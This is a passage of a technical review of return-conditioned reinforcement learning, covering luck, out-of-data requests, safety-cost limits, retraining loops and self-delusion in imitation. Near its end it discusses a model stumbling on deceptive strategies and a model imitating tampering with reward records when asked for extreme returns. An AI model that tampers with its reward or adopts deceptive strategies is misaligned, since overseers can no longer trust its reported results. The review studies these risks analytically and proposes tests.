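The second task was Connect Four against an opponent that fails to block the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. One of the players that produced the data always played in that column, so some of its wins probably depended on the opponent's lapses. The third task was a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. Its data mixed an expert's games with those of a random player. The table shows the best average return, out of a maximum of 1, for each method in these 2022 tests, including ESPER, the fix that Paster and colleagues propose.

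| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper's text gives a different best return, 0.2, which is a win rate of 60 per cent. ESPER does better on either figure, but the comparison with CQL depends on which is right. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5 per cent to all 5 million steps did not improve return conditioning. This fits the theory that the error comes from what the model learns, not from a shortage of examples.

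Also in 2022, Villaflor and colleagues tested simulated driving. In their simplest task, a car follows another along a straight road. Half the time the lead car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds away. The policy driving the rear car has no way to predict which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 points for a crash.

When asked for the highest return in the data, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the lead car braked. That return was possible only if the lead car sped away, so the model drove as if it would. Asking for the average return of the best driver in the data prevented the crashes but made the car too slow when the road was clear. Tuning the requested return by hand gave a better compromise, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best value "quite arbitrary" and expect it to be hard to guess in more complicated settings.

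Villaflor and colleagues then used CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, for two benchmarks. NoCrash measures the share of routes completed in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, and Leaderboard combines route completion, collisions and traffic offences into one score. SPLT is the method they propose to fix the problem.

| | Car-following: trials without a crash | Car-following: return | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: score |
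|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 100% | 58.0 | 95.3% | 51.7 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return requested | 50% | 28.5 | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned request | 100% | 73.4 | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| SPLT | 100% | 78.5 | 96.3% | 68.5 |

In CARLA, asking for the highest return did slightly worse than imitation on NoCrash but clearly better on Leaderboard, with 1.7 collisions per kilometre against 4.6. If optimism had dominated the behaviour, it should have led to more collisions than imitation. Results for the highest request also varied widely between training runs, with a spread of 7 points on NoCrash and 13 on Leaderboard. These tests show that the failure can be severe when a single chance event decides the outcome, but not that it outweighs the benefits of return conditioning in ordinary simulated traffic.

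### Tuning the request

Designers can search for the right request if it is hard to guess. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a policy that takes two requests, one for reward and one for the total cost of unsafe events. Given the obvious requests, the highest reward in the data and the highest cost the designer will accept, the policy exceeded the cost limit in two of nine simulated tasks. In one of them, the cost was more than twice the limit.

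Wachi and colleagues keep the trained policy and change only the requests. They start with a cautious pair of reward and cost targets known to be safe, measure the resulting reward and cost, and fit a statistical model of how results depend on requests. They then try only new pairs that the model predicts will be safe with high probability. After this search, the policy stayed within the cost limit in all nine tasks. In the task with the worst violation before the search, the cost fell from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit, while the reward score fell only from 0.47 to 0.41.

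The search treats the requested return as a setting with measurable effects, so it doesn't assume the agent will achieve that return. But the guarantee requires nearly deterministic dynamics, and it ensures only that the request is nearly optimal, which may not give a good policy. In the example with actions A and B, the agent still wastes half its attempts under the best request.

### Does the fault lie in the conditioning or the threshold?

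Russo defends conditioning on success and attributes its failures to how people define success. His guarantee that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate applies when success is a yes-or-no outcome, as it is in the example with actions A and B. There, the behaviour policy earned about 0.02 on average and the conditioned policy earned 0.5, a 25-fold improvement that still fell far short of the requested return. Paster and colleagues can be right about the same policy as Russo, because they ask whether the agent achieves what the user requested, while he asks whether it does better than before.

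Russo describes a version that keeps the guarantee when returns vary in size. Designers rescale every return to between 0 and 1, then randomly label each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the two-action example, +10 becomes 1, −10 becomes 0, +6 becomes 0.8 and +4 becomes 0.7, so action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 three quarters of the time. A policy that imitates the successes chooses action 2 with probability 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 60 per cent, the same as after one round of linear reward weighting.

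Russo also proves that three quantities are equal in every state: the relative gain from the new action choices, the distance the policy moves, and the variation in success rate between actions. He measures distance by the *chi-squared divergence*, the average squared relative change in the action probabilities, and variation by the squared ratio of the success rate's standard deviation to its mean. In the example, all three are 4 per cent. The expected success rate rises from 0.625 to 0.65, each action's probability changes by a fifth, and the success rates of 0.5 and 0.75 are each a fifth away from their mean. A designer who sees that conditioning has barely moved the policy can therefore infer that it has achieved little.

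When gains are small, designers are tempted to select more strictly, such as by imitating only runs above some return. The table shows the effect in the two-action example.

| Runs that the model imitates | Probability of action 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50% | 2.5 |
| Runs with Russo's random success label | 40% | 3.0 |
| Runs with a return above 0 | 33% | 3.3 |
| Runs with a return above 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
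| Runs with a return above 6 | 100% | 0.0 |

A moderate threshold does better than the random labels, but a high one leaves only the lucky runs. Russo finds the same pattern with 100 actions, one of which reliably returns about 0.9 while the others average 0.5 and often return close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds select the reliable action, but very high ones favour the volatile actions because these occasionally return more.

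Russo rightly concludes that a threshold is a substitute goal, which can differ from the real one. But this doesn't justify the common practice of requesting a return at or above the highest possible, since that is the most extreme threshold available. Rawat still lists nearly deterministic dynamics among the conditions that return-conditioned methods need to find an optimal policy.

### Conditioning on what luck cannot change

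Paster and colleagues prove a simple test for which requests an agent can reliably meet, assuming unlimited data. Learning that a run met the goal must not change the probabilities of the environment's responses:

P(next state | history, goal met) = P(next state | history).

In the two-action example, a return of 10 fails the test because one can infer from it how the coin landed. The requirement is similar to holding the dynamics fixed in control as inference, except that here the designer meets it by changing the goal.

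Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of similar runs. One network sorts the runs into clusters, and another predicts the next state from the history and the cluster label. The first network is trained to make that prediction worse, which removes information about luck from the labels. Putting every run into one cluster would also do this, so the labels must also help predict the agent's actions. ESPER then averages the returns in each cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on those averages.

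In the two-action example, a good clustering puts all runs with action 1 in one group, with an average return of 0, and those with action 2 in another, with an average return of 5. The user can now ask for 5, a return that no single run earned, and the agent takes action 2. In the gambling task, the versions of ESPER whose labels still helped predict the next state performed worse, as the theory implies. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment and that its two competing networks can be hard to train.

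SPLT drops the requested return. Villaflor and colleagues train one model of what drivers do and another of how traffic responds. Each has a small set of switches for different patterns. The driver model has patterns such as following closely or keeping a distance, and the traffic model has patterns such as the lead car braking or continuing. The planner simulates every combination of driving and traffic patterns, at most 256, and chooses the way of driving whose worst outcome is best.

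This restores the separation between what the agent controls and what it doesn't. The planner is also explicitly pessimistic about risk. In the two-action example, it compares −10 with +4 and takes action 2. But it would also choose a certain return of 4 over an action that nearly always returns 100 and occasionally returns 3. That caution may suit a car in traffic, and designers who don't want it can average over the simulated futures instead.

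A third repair conditions on the *advantage*, the difference between an action's average return and the state's average return. In the two-action example, the state's average is 2.5, so action 1 has an advantage of −2.5 and action 2 an advantage of +2.5. A model trained on the labels "positive" and "negative" will always take action 2 when asked for "positive". The true advantage averages over chance events, so it gives no information about how the next coin will fall.

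In practice, designers have to estimate the advantage, and a crude estimate lets luck affect the labels again. Suppose they subtract the state's average return from the return of a single run. The four possible results then score +7.5, −12.5, +3.5 and +1.5. If every score above zero counts as positive, a third of the positive labels go to action 1, and if only the top quarter counts, all of them go to action 1.

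*RTPO* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act over many turns, separates the parts of such a score:

return − overall average = later luck + true advantage + effect of the earlier state.

For a lucky run of action 1, this is 7.5 = 10 − 2.5 + 0. The luck (10) is four times the size of the true advantage (−2.5) and has the opposite sign, so training on this run would encourage the worse action.

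### Robots trained with advantage labels

The most prominent recent use of the idea is in robotics. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Its training method, RECAP, uses a second network to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete, with a heavy penalty for failure. RECAP uses this network to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's text input. Corrections by human operators are always labelled positive. The model learns from both good and bad actions, and at run time its input includes "Advantage: positive".

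The robots learned to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. Adding their own practice runs and human corrections to the training data more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In a stricter test, which required a T-shirt's collar to face up, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time after two rounds of practice. On a simpler laundry task, RECAP completed far more items per hour than advantage-weighted regression did with the same data. One likely reason is that RECAP learns from the poor runs, which weighting nearly discards.

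RECAP reduces the luck problem but doesn't solve it. When the robots learn from practice, the estimate adds the rewards over the next 50 steps, about one second of movement, to the second network's prediction for the rest of the task. The prediction averages over most later luck, but if a sleeve happens to fall into place within that second, the preceding movement gets the credit. In the earlier stage of training on general data, the estimate uses the outcome of the entire run, so all later luck counts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this version is noisier but report that it works well with large amounts of varied data.

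A stricter cut-off for a positive label is more likely to select lucky moments. About 40 per cent of the practice data usually qualified, but Amin and colleagues wanted faster folding for T-shirts and shorts, so they raised the cut-off until only about 10 per cent did. This did no visible harm, as the robot became faster and kept its success rate above 90 per cent. Folding a shirt probably involves little luck compared with the real differences between quick and slow movements.

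Noise may become a bigger problem as a policy improves. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of estimating advantages on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task. For one common method, the estimate had the correct sign about 68 per cent of the time early in training, and this later fell towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is probably because a good policy's actions differ little in quality, so chance accounts for more of the measured difference. A yes-or-no label is vulnerable to this kind of error, but the figures may not carry over to RECAP, because folding laundry is far more complex than CartPole and RECAP's value network is much larger.

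Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7*, went back to conditioning on outcomes. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) label each training run with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and mark the segments that contain mistakes. At run time, they request a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than 85 per cent of past runs. A run can be short or free of mistakes partly by luck, so these labels can in principle mislead the model in the same way as a raw return. The requested length is short but well within the range of the data, which limits the effect.

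The model did worse on every task in the comparison without the labels, especially in successes per hour. A single general model with the labels matched the versions that RECAP had trained for individual tasks, and was faster at varied laundry and box building. Part of its training data came from those specialised robots, so it also benefited from their earlier practice. Neither robot study measures how often a label reflects luck instead of skill. Their results are good evidence that conditioning on outcomes or advantages works for tasks like these, but they don't show how it would work where chance has more influence on the result.

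## Requests outside the data and training on one's own results

Users of return-conditioned policies generally want better results than most past runs achieved, so they request returns that are rare in the data or missing from it. These requests cause problems even when every action has a fixed result.

### Rare returns in a world without luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a small deterministic problem. Each run lasts H steps, and the agent's first action leads to one of two places. In the better place, one action earns 1 point and lets the agent repeat it, but the behaviour policy chooses it only a tenth of the time. In the worse place, the corresponding action earns half a point, and the behaviour policy chooses it half the time. In both places, the other action ends the earnings.

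Earning 3 points in the better place takes three one-in-ten choices in a row, a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the worse place it takes six even chances in a row, or 1 in 64. Most runs that earned 3 points therefore went through the worse place, and a model asked for 3 points usually goes there too. Each further point requested multiplies the odds of going to the worse place by 2.5. The model favours the better place only when asked for more than H/2 points, which is more than the worse place can yield. Such returns have a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), or one run in ten billion with 20 steps.

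A method that estimates the value of actions needs far less data. A hundred visits to the better place contain about ten examples of the one-point action, which is enough to learn that the agent can repeat it. The method can then calculate the value of repeating it. The return-conditioned model needs more data because it learns from the totals of complete runs, and almost none of them repeat the action often enough.

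An even smaller example comes from *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023). The best plan has two steps and earns 2, but no recorded run earned 2 from the start. Both first actions appear equally often among the runs that earned 1. If the model treats a request for 2 like a request for 1, the nearest it has seen, it takes the wrong first action half the time.

### Requests beyond the data

Rawat notes that the training objective does not constrain what a model does at returns far above those in the data. Training does not label higher returns as better, so a very high request is only an unfamiliar input, and the response depends on how the network generalises. In the problem with two places, a network that extended the trend from low returns would head for the worse place more and more consistently as the requested return rose.

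Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a small network whose only inputs are the current state and the requested average reward. On low-quality data from a simulated walking robot, RvS did better as the request rose to about the best return in the data. Above that, its performance dropped sharply, while the Decision Transformer's did not.

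Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the original transformer held up because it could ignore the request. A transformer combines its inputs using *attention*, a set of weights that add up to one, and it can give an unusual request almost no weight. To test this, they merged the return and the state into a single input, so the model could not ignore one without ignoring the other. The merged version followed requests closely, but its performance fell quickly once the requested returns exceeded those in the data. The original model thus seems to be robust because it ignores the request.

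Their fix trains the network to respond to very high requests by acting as in the best runs. During training, they take runs with returns in the top 5 per cent, raise the recorded return beyond the highest in the data, and penalise the network for departing from the recorded actions. Together with extra weight on high-return runs, this improved RvS by 18 per cent and the Decision Transformer by 8 per cent on walking and running tasks.

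Chen and colleagues found that on the Atari game Seaquest, the Decision Transformer could respond successfully to requests for returns higher than any in its data. But they say the model can do this only sometimes, and a user can't know in advance whether it will work on a given task.

### Requests that the model barely uses

Chen and colleagues also reported a high correlation between requested and achieved returns on every task they tested. Later measurements are less favourable. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained a Decision Transformer on data from a simulated four-legged robot. Whatever return they requested, the robot collected reward at a nearly constant pace and ended far above the request. The model's first attention layer put most of its weight on the states and very little on the requested returns.

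Their own model, RADT, processes the returns separately. One component applies attention to the requested returns alone, so states cannot draw attention away from them. Another uses the current request to rescale and shift the network's representation of each state and action. Tanaka and colleagues requested seven returns spread across the range of the data and measured the average gap between requested and achieved returns, as a percentage of that range. Over twelve robot datasets, the gap fell from 19.5% for the Decision Transformer to 10.8% for RADT. Over four Atari games, it fell from 67% to 21%, but most of that drop came from Qbert. Without Qbert, it fell from 28% to 14%.

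*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* repairs the training objective instead. Its method, Q-ALIGN DT, also learns to estimate the value of each action. During training, it randomly raises or lowers the request and penalises the model if the value of its chosen action moves in the opposite direction. The table shows typical gaps between requested and achieved scores, on a scale where an expert scores 100. QT, another variant, also uses value estimates but pushes the model towards valuable actions whatever the request.

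| | Average over nine datasets | Running robot, data from practice | Running robot, half expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 30.9 | 19.8 |
| RADT | 18.6 | 50.2 | 17.6 |
| QT | 34.2 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 17.8 | 1.2 |

On a third dataset for the running robot, the Decision Transformer's usual top score is about 43 and its gap is 29. If requests range evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scored 43 would have a gap of about 30. A model that met every request up to 43 and scored 43 on all higher requests would have a gap of about 25. The request therefore has almost no effect on the Decision Transformer's score on this task.

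In a later test, RADT did much worse than the Decision Transformer on the practice data, although Tanaka and colleagues had found it clearly better on the same kind of data. This is probably because they requested only returns within the range of the data, while the later test covered the whole scale. If so, this is the same trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues found, in which a model whose actions must depend on the request is more likely to do badly when the request is outside its training data.

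Q-ALIGN DT avoids the trade-off because its value estimates establish that a higher request should lead to a better action. If the data cover every action, its response to an unlimited request approaches the action with the highest estimated value. The method works well, but it relies on the value estimates that return conditioning was meant to avoid, so its responses to extreme requests are only as sound as those estimates.

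In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove all the requested returns from the transformer's input. They use only the latest one, to rescale and shift the output just before the model picks an action. The original Decision Transformer receives the current request and all the earlier ones, but the earlier ones differ from it only by rewards the agent has already collected. Those rewards normally add nothing useful to the record of states and actions.

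The average score on nine robot datasets rose from 75 to 83, and almost half of the total gain came from one hopping task, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Hiding the earlier requests from the original model made little difference, so the way the request enters the network matters more than whether the model sees earlier requests. Wang and colleagues measured only scores, so their results don't show whether the model follows requests more closely.

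They also tested the game 2048, where the Decision Transformer scored 0.93 out of 1. Paster and colleagues had measured 0.57 with the same data and used the result as evidence that the model copies lucky runs, so part of that earlier failure must have come from the implementation.

### When the request is a safety limit

Some models take a requested cost as well as a requested return, where cost counts unsafe events such as collisions. A user who enters a cost of 20 usually means "at most 20". But the model learned from runs labelled with their actual costs, so it treats 20 as a description of the run to imitate. A run with a cost of 5 is then as wrong as one with a cost of 35.

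Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify this confusion in the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) and extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem to cost. The extended guarantee depends on the share of past runs that had both the requested return and the requested cost, which can be tiny when high returns usually come from taking risks. If 5 per cent of runs earned the requested return but only 0.1 per cent did so at the requested cost, the guarantee becomes about 46 times weaker. A safety guarantee has to limit how far the cost can rise above the request, but the theorem as stated limits only how far it can fall below. The same proof method should give both limits.

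Their alternative, RCDT, builds the preference for low cost into training. It gives more weight to safe runs with high returns, uses estimates of action values, and penalises expected cost. The penalty grows while the estimated cost is above a reference level. The table gives average costs as multiples of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. Returns are on a scale set by the worst and best runs in the data.

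| | CDT: cost | CDT: return | RCDT: cost | RCDT: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (17 robot tasks) | 1.09 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 robot tasks) | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Bai and colleagues point out that CDT's costs concentrate around the limit, as one would expect from a model that treats the limit as a target. This holds for the averages but not for most individual tasks. CDT's cost ranged from 0.03 to 3.45 times the limit and came within 20 per cent of it in only 8 of the 34 tasks. The model often fails to match the requested cost, which is a different problem from matching it too closely. CDT exceeded the limit in 11 tasks and RCDT in 5.

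The penalty itself seems to help. On three tasks with speed limits, Bai and colleagues compared RCDT with an otherwise identical version without the penalty. The penalty reduced the cost on all three tasks, with the largest drop from 0.82 to 0.46, and left the return unchanged.

### Retraining on achieved results

If good runs are too rare in the data, developers can use the model to produce more. They run the trained model, label each new run with what it achieved, train on the new runs and repeat. The Decision Transformer corresponds to one round of this loop, and upside-down reinforcement learning can repeat it many times.

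*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that the loop can fail to reach the best policy when outcomes are partly random. In its example, half the requests are for the agent to reach place 0 and half are for place 1. Actions 0 and 1 each lead to the place with the same number with probability 0.6, and otherwise to the other place. The best policy always takes the action that matches the request and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

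Suppose the agent starts with this policy. Half of its runs use each action, and 60 per cent of the runs that end in place 1 used action 1. The other 40 per cent were attempts to reach place 0 that went wrong, but the new labels present them as examples of how to reach place 1. After retraining, the agent therefore takes action 1 only 60 per cent of the time when asked for place 1. Its success rate falls to

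0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Further rounds change nothing, because the agent still uses both actions equally often overall. The policy here settles immediately at a worse level, although the paper's title uses the word "diverge".

| Chance that an action works as intended | Best success rate | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
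| 100% | 100% | 100% |

This is consistent with Russo's proof that imitating successful runs never lowers the success rate, because his theorem concerns success at the goal the agent was pursuing. If the developers kept only the runs that ended in the requested place, all the successful runs for place 1 would have used action 1, and the policy would remain optimal. The harm comes from relabelling failures at one goal as successes at another, which also lets the method learn from every run.

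Schmidhuber originally proposed this simple loop only for deterministic environments. A follow-up by Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, supports that restriction. In environments close enough to deterministic, the loop gives nearly optimal behaviour, at least when the starting data meet certain conditions or the best policy is unique. If each round also mixes in some random action, roughly as the Online Decision Transformer does, the result holds without these conditions. In noisier environments, a tiny change in the dynamics can cause a sudden jump in performance. The proofs cover small problems with exact learning, so they offer little information about errors from neural networks.

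### Could gradual retraining be safer?

There is also a safety argument for this loop, whose general form is called online generative modelling. A model that starts by imitating competent people will rarely do things that people never do, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Imitation alone keeps it near the level of the best people in the data, but retraining on its own runs could take it further. Because each round imitates earlier behaviour, a new strategy should become common only gradually. If the model stumbled on a deceptive strategy, people might notice the first clumsy attempts and give them low scores before the strategy became common.

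When a model trains on its own results, its improvement depends heavily on the return requested. A fixed request, such as 100 points, doesn't push the model to score higher once it can earn 100. A request for the 95th percentile of past returns rises as the model improves, but keeps it close to what it has already done. Weighting returns exponentially is more aggressive, because a high enough return can make a rare action common in a single round.

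The percentile version still rewards luck. In the two-action example, the requested return is +10, so the model always takes action 1 and its new data contain no examples of the better action. Keeping a fixed share of human runs in the data, perhaps half, would preserve those examples and slow any drift away from human behaviour.

The safety argument is also weaker where a harmful strategy differs only slightly from an acceptable one, because the model could quickly adopt the harmful one. Unfamiliar inputs may produce new behaviour without any retraining. If the model keeps training on its own results for long enough, behaviour that was once strange becomes part of the data it imitates.

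One reply to the argument concerns the source of the improvement. Suppose the model generates entire runs itself, including the outcomes and rewards, and then trains on all of them equally. On average it learns nothing, because a model that produces A 70 per cent of the time will see A in 70 per cent of its new data. In symbols, the expected training signal is

E[ ∇ log π(x) ] = 0,

where x is a run drawn from the model π and ∇ is the direction in which training would move it. The new information has to come from the real environment, which determines what actually happened and how much reward it earned. Gradual change is therefore no protection if the reward is wrong, since the reward determines which behaviour the next request selects.

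The Atari game Qbert would be a useful test because it has a bug that gives unlimited points. Researchers could measure how long a retrained model takes to find the bug, and whether it then exploits the bug suddenly or over many rounds.

### Extreme returns and corrupted records

A more serious worry is that the recorded reward may be false. If someone asks for a return that honest behaviour almost never achieves, the likeliest explanation for such a return may be that something corrupted the record. A model that imitates runs with that return would then imitate tampering. The argument needs these premises:

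- Some actions can corrupt the record of reward.
- The model has learned about such actions, from its data or from general knowledge.
- Corrupted records show extreme returns more often than honest ones do.
- The model responds to unusual requests roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose tampering occurs in one run in 10,000 and a corrupted record is equally likely to show any whole score from 1 to 100.

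| Recorded score | Probability in an honest run | Probability in a corrupted run | Probability of tampering, given the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 1% | 0.0025% |
| 80 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.00001% | 1% | 91% |

Tampering produces a score of 100 with probability 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, while honest success produces it with a probability of about one in ten million. A request for 80 would rarely lead to tampering, but a request for 100 usually would. An accurate estimate of how such scores arise would be enough to make the model tamper, even without any desire to cheat.

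The last premise is the weakest for the models tested so far, which often ignore extreme requests or respond to them erratically. The second premise also fails for a small game-playing network whose data contain no tampering. It is more plausible for a language model trained on text about people falsifying results. If the corruption comes from random faults rather than actions, asking for a high score gives the model no tampering to copy.

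None of the return-conditioning experiments described here tests the argument, because the agent cannot alter how their simulators compute the reward. Researchers could test it by adding a few runs in which some action changes the displayed score, then gradually raising the request to see when the model starts taking that action.

A simple precaution is to avoid fixed extreme requests. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2022, predicts which returns are plausible in the current situation, then draws its request from that prediction with a tilt towards higher returns. If the tilt in the example above multiplied a score's chances by 2.7 for every ten points, the model would still request 50 about 245 times as often as 100. If the tilt multiplied them by 2.7 for every point, most requests would be near 100 and the precaution would no longer work. Even a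 plausible request can select for luck, as a request for +10 does in the two-action example.

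## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A return-conditioned policy can fail because the user's request selects runs that succeeded by luck. A model that imitates an expert can fail without any such request if the expert knew something the model cannot observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) traces the second failure to how the model interprets its own past actions. In the training data, each action reflected the expert's knowledge, and the model interprets its own actions the same way, even though they aren't based on that knowledge.

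### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show what the expert knew beforehand. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box someone opens, and o what they find.

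The model forecasts the expert perfectly. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know θ, so it picks at random and opens box 1. If it updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

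The model now assigns probability 1 to finding a prize, and it would have done the same after choosing box 2, but it will find the frog half the time.

The correct method is to treat the choice as an intervention, written do(a). The model picks box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is, so the choice says nothing about θ:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

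Once the model has also seen the contents of the box, the two posteriors are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The intervention removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen this action if θ were true. It keeps P(o | θ, a), so the model still learns from the effects of its actions. If the intervening model finds a frog, it infers that the prize is in the other box. The conditioning model assigned zero probability to finding a frog, so its posterior is undefined if it finds one.

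The right calculation also depends on the causal order. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the choice would be sound evidence of where the prize is. Records of θ, a and o would look the same whether the choice put the prize there or the prize was there already, so someone has to supply the causal order. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the problem because its model of the world assigns no probability to actions and uses them only to select which outcome probabilities apply.

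### Repeated choices and Thompson sampling

With a single choice, the delusion distorts only the forecast, because both boxes were equally good choices. Over a sequence of choices, it also affects what the model does next. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and picks it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent.

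Suppose the model tries arm 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that arm 3 is the best was 20 per cent, and it now becomes

conditioning: (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

intervening: 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 8%.

The conditioning model becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing with it. The expert is six times as likely to pick an arm when that arm is the best, while a loss on the arm is only three times as likely when it isn't the best. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm.

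Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model chose a wrong arm 19 times in one run, chose a different wrong arm 14 times in another, and settled on the best arm in the third. With intervening, it found the best arm in all three runs and chose it in at least eight of the last ten rounds. Six runs can only illustrate the difference between the methods, and the choices look less noisy than the description allows. An exact imitator would choose an arm only 60 per cent of the time even when sure of it, but in one run the model chose the best arm 15 times in a row.

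To act correctly in a sequence, the model averages the expert's action probabilities over everything it still considers possible:

P(next action | do(past actions), observations) = Σ P(next action | θ, history) × P(θ | do(past actions), observations),

where the sum runs over θ. An easy way to draw an action from this average is to draw one value of θ from the posterior and do what the expert would do if it were true. This is Thompson sampling, the exploration method that did well against soft Q-learning. Here nobody adds it to encourage exploration, because it follows from imitating an informed expert while uncertain. The conditioning model also acts on a guess about θ, but its earlier guesses have already distorted the probabilities it draws from.

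Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a similar five-armed problem over 2,000 steps, varying how reliable the expert and the feedback were. Intervening matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Conditioning worked in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. In one failing case, the conditioning model always repeated its first random choice, so it was right a fifth of the time.

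A less reliable expert reduces the danger. If the expert above chose the best arm 36 per cent of the time and each other arm 16 per cent, the ratio would be 2.25 instead of 6, and a loss would count against the arm as it should. Swamy and colleagues connect this problem to a fault engineers had often seen in self-driving systems, which kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

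### Goals and returns as false evidence

Ortega and colleagues argue that conditioning on a goal or a return causes the same error. Suppose that on one day in ten, box 1 holds 50 coins and box 2 is empty. On the other days, box 1 is empty and box 2 holds 10 coins. A model is trained on data from someone who opened boxes at random. When conditioned on a return of 50 coins, it infers that today is one of the rare days and opens box 1. This earns 5 coins on average, while box 2 would earn 9.

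A user's request for a return of 50 is no evidence of what day it is, even though a return of 50 in a record proves that the day was rare. Treating the request as if it were a recorded return is an error similar to selecting lucky runs, except that here the luck was settled before the model acted.

Treating the request as an intervention doesn't solve this, because the request would then no longer carry information about which action to take either, and the model would go back to opening boxes at random. The designer has to compare something else, such as the average return of each box.

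### Where the problem disappears

If the model can see everything the expert relied on, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. For example, if a label on the box showed what was inside, the model's choice would add nothing to what it knows about θ. Observations that don't state the hidden fact outright also suffice if they are rich enough to reveal it. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to have little effect in many practical domains, though they don't measure how many.

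They also distinguish self-delusion from errors caused by confounded training data. In the earlier hospital example, a model that infers from the records that the strong drug makes people sick is wrong about the drug's effect, because the severity of the illness influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Better data could correct this error. A model that treats its own prescription as evidence about the patient makes a different mistake, which more records of doctors' decisions would not fix. It can make this mistake even if its estimate of the drug's effect is exact and it predicts doctors' prescriptions perfectly.

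### Two kinds of error signal

The examples so far give the model an explicit formula for θ, but a neural network learns only to map a history to a prediction. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training procedure that produces the intervening answer without the formula:

1. The trainer draws a task and shows the hidden fact to the expert, but not to the model.
2. The model predicts the expert's next action, then draws its own action from that prediction.
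3. The expert reveals what it would have done at this point, and the model pays a penalty of −log P(expert's action). This is the *counterfactual* signal, because nobody carries out the expert's action.
4. The environment responds to the model's action, and the model pays a penalty of −log P(observation). This is the *factual* signal.

The history contains only the model's own actions and their results. In the prize-or-frog problem, the model finds a frog half the time when it opens box 1, so it learns to forecast a prize with probability 1/2. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model learns the intervening probabilities for both actions and observations. They didn't train a network this way, and their slot-machine experiment used the exact formulas instead.

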